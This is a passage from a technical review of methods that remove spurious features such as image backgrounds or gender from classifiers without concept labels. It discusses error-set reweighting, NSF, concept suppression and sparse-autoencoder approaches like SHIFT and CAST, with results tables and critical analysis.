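*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known method based on this idea. It reweights training examples and does not erase any concept. It first trains a network for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a second network on the same data, with the error set repeated many times.

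On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Combining the reported figures with the group sizes gives its approximate composition:

| Group | Share of training images | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Repeating these images helped the second network, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them. However, using the error set to infer which images have mismatched backgrounds would mislabel them.

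*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) applies a related idea to text. While a language model learns a task, a second classifier is trained on its representations to predict whether its answer will be right. When this "success detector" is confident and correct, the example counts for less in training. The reasoning is that a model whose success is so easy to predict is probably using a simple shortcut.

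On tweets, with race as the concept, BLIND reduced BERT's TPR gap from 0.267 to 0.240, while INLP with race labels reduced it to 0.196. On Bias in Bios, the gap did not improve (0.136 before and 0.137 after), but its correlation with the percentage of women in each occupation fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Replacing the success detector with a classifier for race or gender, which requires concept labels, reduced the gap to 0.124 on tweets and 0.122 on Bias in Bios.

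Reweighting can also change what the representation contains. Orgad and Belinkov found that race and gender became harder to extract as the reweighting got stronger. However, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examined a model whose training had used misclassified examples and found that pictures of women still formed a distinct cluster in its embeddings.

### Turning errors into concept labels

An eraser can't simply use the error set in place of Z. In the earlier example, X = (Y + noise, Z + noise), with Y and Z each evenly split, a model that predicts from Z alone misclassifies the examples with Y = 1 and Z = −1 and those with Y = −1 and Z = 1. Together, these examples have a mean X of (0, 0), and so do the correctly classified ones. The cross-covariance between X and the error indicator is therefore zero, and LEACE would delete nothing.

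A similar cancellation may have limited BLIND. With BERT, its success detector was right 85% of the time on biographies and 76% on tweets. BERT's own test accuracy was 86% and 78%, so a detector that always predicted success would probably have done about as well.

The solution is to compare misclassified and correctly classified examples within each task class. Misclassified waterbirds should mostly be on land, and misclassified landbirds mostly on water. TC-LEACE could then use the error indicator as its concept label. If the model relies only on the spurious feature Z, the difference between the two groups' average representations lies exactly along the concept axis.

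Real classifiers also use the task feature, which makes their errors less informative. Suppose Y and Z agree on 95% of examples and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A standard linear discriminant gives the task coordinate about twice the weight of the concept coordinate. It is right on 99.6% of the examples where Y and Z agree and 81% of the others. Many of its errors have an unusually weak task coordinate, so the difference between the averages is about (0.83, 1.82), which is 24° from the concept axis. If TC-LEACE deletes this direction, a new classifier is right on 84% of the examples where Y and Z agree and 99.6% of the others. Worst-group accuracy therefore rises only from 81% to 84%. With the true concept labels, TC-LEACE would raise it to 97.7%.

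The more a model relies on the spurious feature, the better its errors work as concept labels. This is a reason to stop training the first network early, as JTT does, or to bias it deliberately, as Learning from Failure does with a loss that gives easy examples more weight.

There seems to be no published test of LEACE or INLP fitted to an error set. The closest method is probably *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025). For each class, it compares the median activation of each embedding coordinate in misclassified and correctly classified examples. It sets to zero every coordinate whose median is higher among the misclassified examples, then retrains the final layer. Because it deletes whole coordinates, it can also remove task information that shares a coordinate with the spurious feature. Zheng and colleagues prove that the procedure brings a simplified linear model closer to an unbiased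 one. In their proof, however, the weight on the spurious feature stays the same, and the improvement comes from a better weight on the task feature.

Other methods take pseudo-labels from a biased model without relying on its errors:

- *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) treats a first model's predictions as labels for the spurious attribute and uses them to choose pairs of examples for further training. It reports that these labels don't have to be very accurate.
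- Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, split each image into learned concepts and look for those that most strongly drive a biased classifier on its confident examples. They use the resulting pseudo-labels to train separate task and spurious features, and project each set away from the other. But the bird and the background usually agree in confident examples, so a concept that represents the bird could also score highly.

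### One gradient step on the misclassified images

Vitry and colleagues use the errors to choose among directions that they have already found in the network. Their method needs a finished classifier and an audit set, which is a set of held-out images with task labels. For the class "landbird", it works like this:

1. Take the images that the classifier calls landbirds and cut them into patches. Record each patch's activations after the network's last ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.
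2. Factorise the matrix of activations, A, into A ≈ UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. The columns of W are the concept vectors (ten per class for photographs), and U records how much of each concept every patch contains.
3. Find the false negatives (landbirds that the classifier calls waterbirds) and the false positives (waterbirds that it calls landbirds). Approximate each image's activations a by a non-negative combination of the concept vectors. A concept is active if its coefficient is above zero.
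4. Take one gradient step on the activations, a′ = a − d∇L, where L is the loss for the correct label and d is the step size. The network's weights don't change. Replace any negative activations with zero and compute the coefficients again.
5. Measure how often the step activates each concept on false negatives and how often it deactivates the concept on false positives, subtracting any changes in the opposite direction. The average of the two is the concept's bias score.
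6. Repeat this for the other class. For every new image, subtract the components along all concepts that score above 0.55, rescale the activations to their original length, and pass them to the unchanged final layer.

A landbird misclassified as a waterbird still looks like a landbird, so the error probably came from the lack of a forest background. A waterbird misclassified as a landbird doesn't look like a landbird, so a forest background probably misled the classifier. A concept that represents the forest should therefore appear after the step in the first case and disappear in the second.

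The gradient itself contains little information about individual images. The layers after the last ReLU are linear, so with two classes the step always follows the difference between their weight vectors, towards the correct class. Vitry and colleagues set d to 20,000, which is probably large enough for the step to swamp the original activations. If so, the active concepts after the step are nearly the same for every false negative, and likewise for every false positive. For a concept that the final layer treats as evidence for landbirds, the score is then

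½ (1 + share of false positives with the concept − share of false negatives with it)

On this reading, a score above 0.55 only requires the concept's activation rate to be more than 10 percentage points higher in false positives than in false negatives. That threshold is easy to meet, especially when the audit set contains few errors.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the results when Vitry and colleagues suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The digits are coloured, and colour is the spurious feature in the biased model. Both digit rows use an audit set in which digit and colour are correlated.

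| Dataset | No suppression | Concepts above 0.55 | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Digits, biased model | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Digits, unbiased model | 88.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |

The gain of 17.9 points on Waterbirds is clear, and average accuracy also rose by about four points. But Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 on this dataset. They used masks of the birds to measure how much background each concept's patches contained, and found that concepts scoring above 0.55 consisted mostly of background. They also used the masks to help choose the patch size and the number of concepts. Someone looking for an unknown feature could not make these choices this way, because they would not know what to mask.

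On the digits, no concept in an unbiased model scored above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would have avoided false alarms. At a threshold of 0.55, the method flagged between one and two concepts per unbiased model on average, and suppressing them reduced worst-group accuracy. Suppression reduced it in the biased models too, possibly because the colour directions also contained information about the digit's shape.

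CelebA is a fairer test, because Vitry and colleagues reused their Waterbirds settings there. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10.4 points, but the results for random concepts varied so much (±17.9) that the comparison with them is weak. The flagged concepts also matched gender poorly. Their average correlation with the gender labels was 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, and no concept had a correlation above 0.4. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts' average correlation with the background was 0.39.

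Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender involves many parts of the face, which a method based on small patches can't combine into one direction. They think the concepts represent partial clues such as long hair or eye make-up. However, one of the flagged concepts for "blond" consisted of patches of blond hair, and one for "not blond" consisted of patches of dark hair, so the suppression may also have removed information about hair colour, which the task requires. Part of the gain could also come from a general shift towards answering "blond", which would help with blond men whether or not the model still used gender.

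### Examples far from the centre of their class

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for exceptions by their position in the embedding space. They assume that the model represents the spurious feature more strongly than the task feature. A waterbird on land should then lie closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird.

They prove this for a simplified representation X = (BZ, Y, noise), where Y and Z are 1 or −1, B is the strength of the spurious feature, and Z agrees with Y with probability ρ. The average representation of the class Y = 1 is ((2ρ − 1)B, 1, 0), and that of the other class is its negative. An example with Z = Y is always closer to its own class's average. An example with Z = −Y is closer to the other average exactly when

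(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

Suppose a simple classifier assigns each example to the class with the nearest average. If the spurious feature is strong enough, the classifier's errors are exactly the examples where Y and Z disagree. The spurious feature has to be at least 5% stronger than the task feature if Y and Z agree 95% of the time, and at least 41% stronger if they agree 75% of the time.

The method, called neutralising spurious features (NSF), has four steps:

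1. Divide each class into the examples closest to their own class's average and those closer to another one.
2. Average each of the two groups, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In the simplified representation, the spurious feature cancels out and the midpoint is (0, Y, 0).
3. Learn a shift and a scale for every coordinate that bring the embeddings in each class as close as possible to its midpoint. Coordinates that vary within a class shrink.
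4. Retrain the final layer on the new embeddings, drawing equally from the examples that were close to their own average at first and those that became so after step 3.

The third step erases more broadly than LEACE. It shrinks anything that varies within a class, including harmless variation. It can delete a direction that mixes several coordinates only by shrinking each of those coordinates.

The next table compares worst-group accuracies in percent. The spurious feature in this version of MultiNLI is the presence of negation words. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and its spurious feature is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

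| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | NSF | Group DRO with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.1 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 69.9 |
| CheXpert | 31.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

Much of the gain on Waterbirds doesn't require erasure. Sampling equally from the two groups while keeping the original embeddings gave 86.9%. Changing the embeddings without rebalancing the examples gave 87.9%, and doing both gave 91.4% in the same test. When Li and colleagues replaced the groups with random examples, the changed embeddings gave only 74.0%, so the division into groups matters.

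If the spurious feature is too weak, no examples in a class lie closer to another average, and NSF leaves that class out when it learns the shift and scale. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weak biases. For example, when they reversed the roles on CelebA and predicted gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

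The proof assumes that every example with a given Y has the same task coordinate. If that coordinate is noisy, some examples will lie near the wrong average because the bird is hard to recognise. The second group then contains such birds as well as birds on unusual backgrounds, and the midpoint loses part of the task feature.

### When errors carry no signal

A network can memorise the training examples that go against the spurious feature, as the one that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did, which leaves no training errors to use. Liu and colleagues avoid this by stopping the first network early. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) trains a linear classifier to separate a model's errors from its correct answers, which gives a direction that an eraser could delete. This works in the embedding space of CLIP, a separate model. In the original model's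 own space, where training without early stopping had already separated the training classes perfectly, the linear classifier predicted that the model was right on every training example, including the minority examples.

Memorisation doesn't affect errors on held-out images, but there may be too few of them. Suppose a class has 1,000 held-out examples, the model misclassifies 50, and the whitened embeddings have 768 coordinates. By the earlier formula, the squared error in the estimated difference between the averages of the misclassified and correctly classified examples is about 16, while the true squared difference can't exceed 21, so the estimated direction would be largely noise. When a model makes few mistakes, Vitry and colleagues recommend using targeted tests to find more.

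Wrong task labels are more harmful because they produce errors that point to the task feature. If someone labels a landbird "waterbird" and the model correctly classifies it as a landbird, the image counts as a misclassified waterbird. In the linear discriminant example, 1,000 images contain about 50 exceptions, of which the model misclassifies about 10. Mislabelling 1% of the images would add about 10 errors unrelated to the background. NSF would be especially vulnerable if the background were too weak to separate the exceptions. The mislabelled landbirds could then make up the whole second group, and averaging them equally with the real waterbirds would cancel out the bird feature.

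### Choosing settings without group labels

Every method in this section has settings, such as when to stop the first network or how many concepts to suppress. Researchers usually choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Liu and colleagues measured how much this helps by also choosing the settings by average accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies on the test sets, in percent:

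| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest loss at each point in training. Without validation labels, all three methods did worse than ordinary training did with those labels (72.6% and 47.2%). One reason is that JTT works well on Waterbirds only if the first network trains for about 40 to 60 passes through the data, and average accuracy doesn't reliably show when that network's errors best match the exceptions.

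Group labels can also affect results in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues list JTT as a method that doesn't use validation group labels, but the Waterbirds and CelebA results they report for it are ones Liu and colleagues obtained using those labels. NSF uses no group labels, but it learns its shift and scale from the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, which makes it much easier to find an average without the background. The CelebA result is better evidence because that validation set was not balanced by gender.

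One alternative is to choose settings by worst-class accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023) does this when the spurious attribute is unknown in both the training and validation data, because the classes are then the only groups available. Results from Vitry and colleagues give this choice some support. On Waterbirds and CelebA, suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-class accuracy by 8.5 and 5.1 points, while suppressing random ones lowered it, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would have chosen the better option on both datasets.

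Worst-class accuracy works best when the worst group belongs to a rare or difficult class, as waterbirds on land and blond men do. It can fail when the classes are equally common and have the same number of exceptions. In the linear discriminant example, the discriminant scores 98.7% on each class, while a classifier that uses only the task coordinate scores 97.7%. Choosing by worst-class accuracy would therefore favour the classifier that still relies on the concept.

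Orgad and Belinkov use a different rule for BLIND, choosing the strongest reweighting that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy. Applied to erasers in the same example, this rule would allow TC-LEACE with the true labels. It would exclude LEACE with the true labels, which reduces overall accuracy to 58%, and TC-LEACE with the error set, which reduces it to 85%. But an eraser that deletes a harmless feature would also pass, so high accuracy isn't evidence that the spurious feature is gone.

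## Learned features that a person or a language model judges

If every waterbird in the training and audit images were on water and every landbird on land, a classifier that used only the background would make no mistakes, so the error-based methods would have no errors to use. A person could still reject the background as irrelevant, but only if they could see that the classifier was using it. Sparse autoencoders may help because they split a representation into features that people can inspect one at a time.

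### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder turns a representation x into a longer vector h of activations, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each activation by its own column of W_D and adds up the results to reconstruct x. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

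‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so only a few columns are used to reconstruct each representation. Training also keeps every column at unit length, because otherwise it could reduce the second term just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. A newer type, the TopK SAE, has no penalty on the activations and instead keeps only the K largest.

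Each column, together with its activation, is a feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the representation has coordinates. The training used about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text and no concept labels. The reconstructions missed between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the part of the model.

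People find these features easier to interpret than the model's neurons, which are the individual coordinates of its vectors. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of both from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The neurons with the largest effect on a classifier of biographies averaged 36.0, while the features with the largest effect averaged 81.5.

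A concept label describes one example, but a judgement about a learned feature applies to every example in which the feature is active. Someone who sees that a feature responds to women's names can reject it once, without labelling any biographies. Kiepura and colleagues chose their SAE directions automatically, so their method didn't use this kind of supervision.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

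Marks and colleagues built a method around such judgements, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios with a training set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Nothing in these labels shows whether the task is to predict profession or gender. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's representations of the biographies, then applied SHIFT:

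1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature's activation were zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the change from gradients. If a feature has an activation of 3, and each additional unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. They kept the 67 features with an average effect above a threshold.
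2. Have a person judge each of these features. The person sees the passages of general text in which the feature is most active, and the words whose probabilities change most without it. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of them responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
3. Set the activations of the rejected features to zero whenever the model runs.
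4. If necessary, retrain the linear classifier on the same biographies.

The third step removes less than a projection would. SHIFT subtracts only f(x)v, where v is the feature's direction and f(x) is its activation. It therefore keeps whatever other features contribute along v, and it doesn't directly change a representation in which the feature is inactive. This subtraction doesn't guarantee linear guardedness.

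The table gives results, in percent, on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Agreement with gender is the share of predictions that match the gender label, and 50% is ideal.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
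| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns show how the predictions changed. The original classifier's accuracy was about 99% on male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT with retraining, accuracy was 95% on the first pair of groups and 91% on the second. Overall accuracy was as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used a biography of a female professor or male nurse.

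Retraining was a demanding test, because gender still predicted every training label perfectly. If gender had remained as easy to read as profession, the new classifier would probably have used it. These figures describe the classifier's predictions, but they don't measure leakage.

The keyword method replaces each representation with its similarity to words such as "hospital" and "tenure". It also needs no gender labels, and achieved much of the improvement. Someone who can describe the task well may therefore not need an SAE, although SHIFT did better here.

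The comparison with features chosen by labels is less informative than it looks, because each method removed 55 of the same 67 features and at least 43 of those removed had to be the same. The worst-group figure of 62.9% is also inconsistent with the other two figures in its row. With four equal groups, those two figures imply an average accuracy of 93% for male professors and female nurses and 84% for the other two groups. If one group in either pair were at 62.9%, the other group in that pair would need an accuracy above 100%.

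Marks and colleagues emphasise that SHIFT doesn't require knowing the unintended signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because they judged the features themselves and had built the data so that gender was the shortcut. A stricter test would use judges who knew only that the task was to recognise professions.

### A language model as the judge

A person can judge 67 features, but a large dictionary contains thousands. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tried a language model as the judge in SHIFT, using it to filter features already selected for containing information about the spurious attribute. The scores before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.81, and the model judged most of the selected features interpretable. The filter therefore had little to correct, and the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would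 find the spurious features by itself.

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) use a language model to judge a whole dictionary of learned features. The task is to predict from a hospital discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving. The data contain 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died. A classifier might rely on templates, separators or standard phrases in the notes, which reflect how a hospital writes rather than how ill the patient is.

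Mu and Chen's method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), trains SAEs with 8,192 features on the internal representations of two medical language models. For each feature that is ever active, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reads the ten passages that activate it most, then writes a description, assigns a category, and labels the feature as related or unrelated to 30-day mortality. Mu and Chen run this three times and reject a feature only if every run classifies it both as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' identities, and as unrelated to mortality.

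CAST subtracts the contributions of all rejected features from the representations, then trains the layers after the SAE on the result. It doesn't first rank features by their effect, as SHIFT does, because a language model can judge the whole dictionary, which takes up to 24,576 judgements per SAE. Mu and Chen cite an earlier 2025 method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which also removes SAE concepts during fine-tuning to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias.

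The next table compares CAST, using TopK SAEs, with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the identified artefacts from the text. It gives the AUC for predicting death.

| Model and layer of the SAE | Fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the text | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
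| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

CAST beat fine-tuning in three of the four settings. With Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested groups, it beat fine-tuning only for ClinicalBERT. Deleting the artefacts from the text was nearly as good in one setting and clearly worse in the others.

A control experiment indicates that the language model's judgements contain information about which features are useful for the task. Suppressing features the language model had linked to mortality made the predictions worse, while suppressing the same number of artefact features improved them.

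But these results are weak evidence about robustness, because the training and test notes come from the same hospital. A shortcut that works in the training notes should also work in the test notes, so removing it should either lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. The improvement suggests that the suppressed features mostly led the classifier to fit chance patterns. Testing whether CAST removes real shortcuts would require notes from a hospital with different templates, and Mu and Chen list this test as future work.

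### Features that are missing or split

A judge can reject only the features in the SAE's dictionary. The SAE's reconstruction always misses part of the representation, and a shortcut in that part would survive. CAST leaves that part unchanged to preserve medical information that the SAE failed to learn, but this also preserves any shortcut that the SAE failed to learn.

Marks and colleagues partly address this problem by estimating the effect of the reconstruction error on the model's output in the same way as the effect of a feature. If the error has a large effect, the features don't explain everything the classifier uses. This check needs no concept labels, but it can't identify the missing information.

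The dictionary may also split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, for example women in sport, women in politics and women's names. Suppose a single gender feature would have an effect of 0.5. If ten features share that effect equally, each has an effect of 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 would exclude all of them. A lower threshold would include them but also leave more features to judge.

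Karvonen and colleagues designed a score called spurious correlation removal (SCR) to measure how well an SAE isolates a spurious concept. They train a biased probe on data in which, for example, profession and gender are correlated. Then they use labelled data to find the features most strongly associated with gender, set between 5 and 500 of them to zero, and measure how much the probe's accuracy on profession improves.

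SCR replaces SHIFT's human judge with gender labels. A high score means that gender can be removed using the dictionary's features, once someone knows to look for gender. It doesn't show whether a person reading descriptions of those features would have picked out the relevant ones without knowing that gender was the shortcut.

Karvonen and colleagues computed this score for over 200 SAEs. For most types, it fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect this is because larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size, perhaps because their broad features keep each concept from being split. This advantage appeared with the language model Gemma-2-2B but not with the smaller Pythia-160M.

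A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on SCR. It used synthetic data with known features to compare each SAE's score with its true quality. With ten features removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with how closely the dictionary matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the score for removing ten features fell during training for two of the four SAEs tested. Chanin advises against using SCR.

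The perfect dictionary probably scores low because SCR removes a fixed number of features. If one feature contains the whole spurious concept, removing ten also deletes nine others, some of which may be useful for the task. A dictionary that splits the concept into ten features would lose nothing else. SHIFT doesn't have this problem because the judge can reject as many or as few features as necessary.

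SCR's unreliability weakens the evidence that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well, but some evidence remains. Karvonen and colleagues also measured feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate on some examples because a narrower one activates instead. Absorption got worse with dictionary size for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

### Features that mix the task with the shortcut

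The penalty on activations can lead an SAE to merge features that usually occur together. Suppose that "nurse" and "female" correspond to perpendicular unit vectors n and g, and that the representation of a female nurse is n + g. With a separate feature for each, both activations are 1 and the penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature along (n + g)/√2 reconstructs the same representation with an activation of √2, so the penalty is proportional to only about 1.41. If nearly all nurses in the SAE's training text are women, the merged feature can give a lower overall training loss.

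A judge would take this feature to be one for nurses. Keeping it would leave some gender information in place, and rejecting it would delete information about the profession. A strong correlation between the task and the concept therefore causes problems before anyone judges a feature, much as it tilts the directions that LEACE and concept probes find.

Training the SAE on broader text should help, because the correlation is likely to be weaker there. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on general text instead of biographies of male professors and female nurses. But a general collection may contain few examples of a local shortcut, such as one hospital's template. Mu and Chen trained their SAEs on notes from the hospital they studied, which makes its templates easier to learn but also preserves any correlation between those templates and patients' outcomes.

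When a feature responds to several concepts, its strength may still show which one is present. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use this in a method called attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). From labelled examples, they estimate how a feature's activations are distributed for each concept. For an activation a, the probability that it came from the target concept is

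π(a) = f_target(a) / Σ f_c(a)

Here f_c is the density of activations for concept c, the sum covers all the concepts, and the formula treats them as equally common. If an activation a lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's average, APP replaces it with (1 − π(a))a, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With two concepts, an activation of 3 that is four times as likely for the target as for the other has π = 0.8, so APP reduces it to 0.6.

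Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE features still overlap considerably. In one test, they took the 80 coordinates with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these coordinates in the original model, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features.

They took the reduction in accuracy that an intervention caused on the target concept and subtracted the average reduction on the other concepts. By this measure and a similar one for the model's confidence, APP worked better with SAEs than with the original representations in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting whole features to zero, as SHIFT does, worked better with SAEs in only 19 of 40. APP also did less damage than the other methods to the model's ability to predict text.

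These results suggest that removing part of a mixed feature is better than removing all of it. But APP needs a concept label for every example used to estimate the densities, and an unnoticed feature has no such labels. A judge who marks a feature as relevant or irrelevant doesn't provide the densities. The judge would have to describe how the feature's meaning changes with its strength, and someone would have to turn that description into numbers.

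### Descriptions that mislead

Judges usually see only the passages where a feature is most active, and its weaker activations may mean something else. These passages also don't show where the feature fails to activate. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which might respond to 95% of such words but miss the rest because of absorption. A judge who rejected this feature would assume that they had removed the whole concept.

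People also make systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, when it responded to a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. This matters for shortcuts in a text's form, because a judge might keep a formatting feature if its strongest examples happen to share a relevant topic.

Karvonen and colleagues test a description without concept labels by having a language model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature, including passages with weaker activations. A description that predicts poorly is not a safe basis for rejecting or keeping the feature. Good predictions do not guarantee that the feature is meaningful, however. Chanin cites work in which dictionaries of random features scored as well on this test as trained ones.

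Repeating the judgement is a weaker check. In Mu and Chen's experiment, the three runs agreed on whether a feature was an artefact for 87.9% to 93.3% of features, depending on the SAE. But all three used the same language model and kind of evidence, so they could easily repeat the same mistake. No clinician checked the descriptions. Mu and Chen acknowledge that a doctor's review would be better evidence, and that an apparent artefact may contain valid medical information.

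### Recognising the shortcut

Unlike someone writing a prompt for DIAL, a judge doesn't have to think of the shortcut beforehand. If a feature responds only to the mark that a hospital's scanner leaves on its images, a doctor who sees ten such images may notice the mark for the first time and reject the feature. The judge still has to know enough about the task to see that the mark is irrelevant.

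If the judge's instructions list the kinds of feature to reject, whoever writes them must still anticipate the problem. CAST rejects only artefacts of formatting and of removing patients' identities, so it would keep a feature for any other shortcut, such as a patient's insurance status, even if the language model described that feature perfectly.

Some features are also hard to classify as spurious or genuine. One feature in Mu and Chen's model responded to mentions of discharge and lowered the predicted risk of death. These mentions could be evidence of recovery or a habit of the doctor who wrote the note. Another feature responded to palliative care and raised the predicted risk. Palliative care is a sensible predictor if the hospital is only estimating how many patients will die. But if doctors will use the prediction to decide who should receive palliative care, the feature lets the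 model repeat a decision that another doctor has already made.

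## Where unlabelled spurious features lie in representation space

Whether a substitute for concept labels works depends on how the network represents the spurious feature. Clustering, for example, requires the feature to have a large variance, and human judgement of learned features requires the learned dictionary to contain it. The answers to four questions about a feature's location largely determine which erasers can work.

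| Question | Possible answer | Consequence for erasure |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the variance does it account for? | A large share | Deleting the leading components or clusters removes it |
| | A small share | Those methods delete something else, while keeping only the leading components removes it |
| How many dimensions does it fill? | One or two | A linear eraser can remove it with little other damage |
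| | Many | Deleting one or two directions leaves much of it, and deleting more costs task information |
| What is its angle to the task features? | Close to 90° | Deleting its directions leaves the task alone |
| | Close to 0° or 180° | Deleting its directions deletes the task too |
| In which layer and form does the network hold it? | Linear, in the final representation | A linear eraser and a new final layer are enough |
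| | Nonlinear, or in earlier layers | Later layers can use what a linear eraser leaves behind |

### Large or small variance

PCA removal relies on the unwanted feature having a large variance. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) assumes the opposite about a network's attention maps, the matrices that control how its parts exchange information. It keeps the components with the largest singular values as the causal signal and discards those with small ones as spurious or noisy, but it doesn't measure whether the spurious features are in the discarded components.

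In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on Waterbirds, using different parts of the representations from three pretrained image models that they left unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| What the classifier uses | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
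| Whole representation | 60.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| 20 leading principal components | 51.3 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| Coordinates that respond most to the bird | 67.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Task part of a linear autoencoder | 78.7 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| 20 leading components of that task part | 81.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| Whole representation, trained with balanced backgrounds | 82.9 | 94.1 | 94.6 |

Keeping only the 20 leading components lowered worst-group accuracy by eight or nine points in every model, so those components must contain information about the background. They also contain information about the bird, since overall accuracy with ResNet-50 fell only from 83.1% to 81.7%, on test images where a classifier that used only the background would score 50%. Deleting the leading components would therefore remove information about both. Darbinyan and colleagues did not test deletion, but their results suggest that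 a simple rule based on variance is unlikely to separate the two features.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests why a background might have a large variance. When networks learned an easy feature and a hard one together, the easy feature dominated the representation's variance. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. Spurious features are often easy to learn, so they may often have a large variance too.

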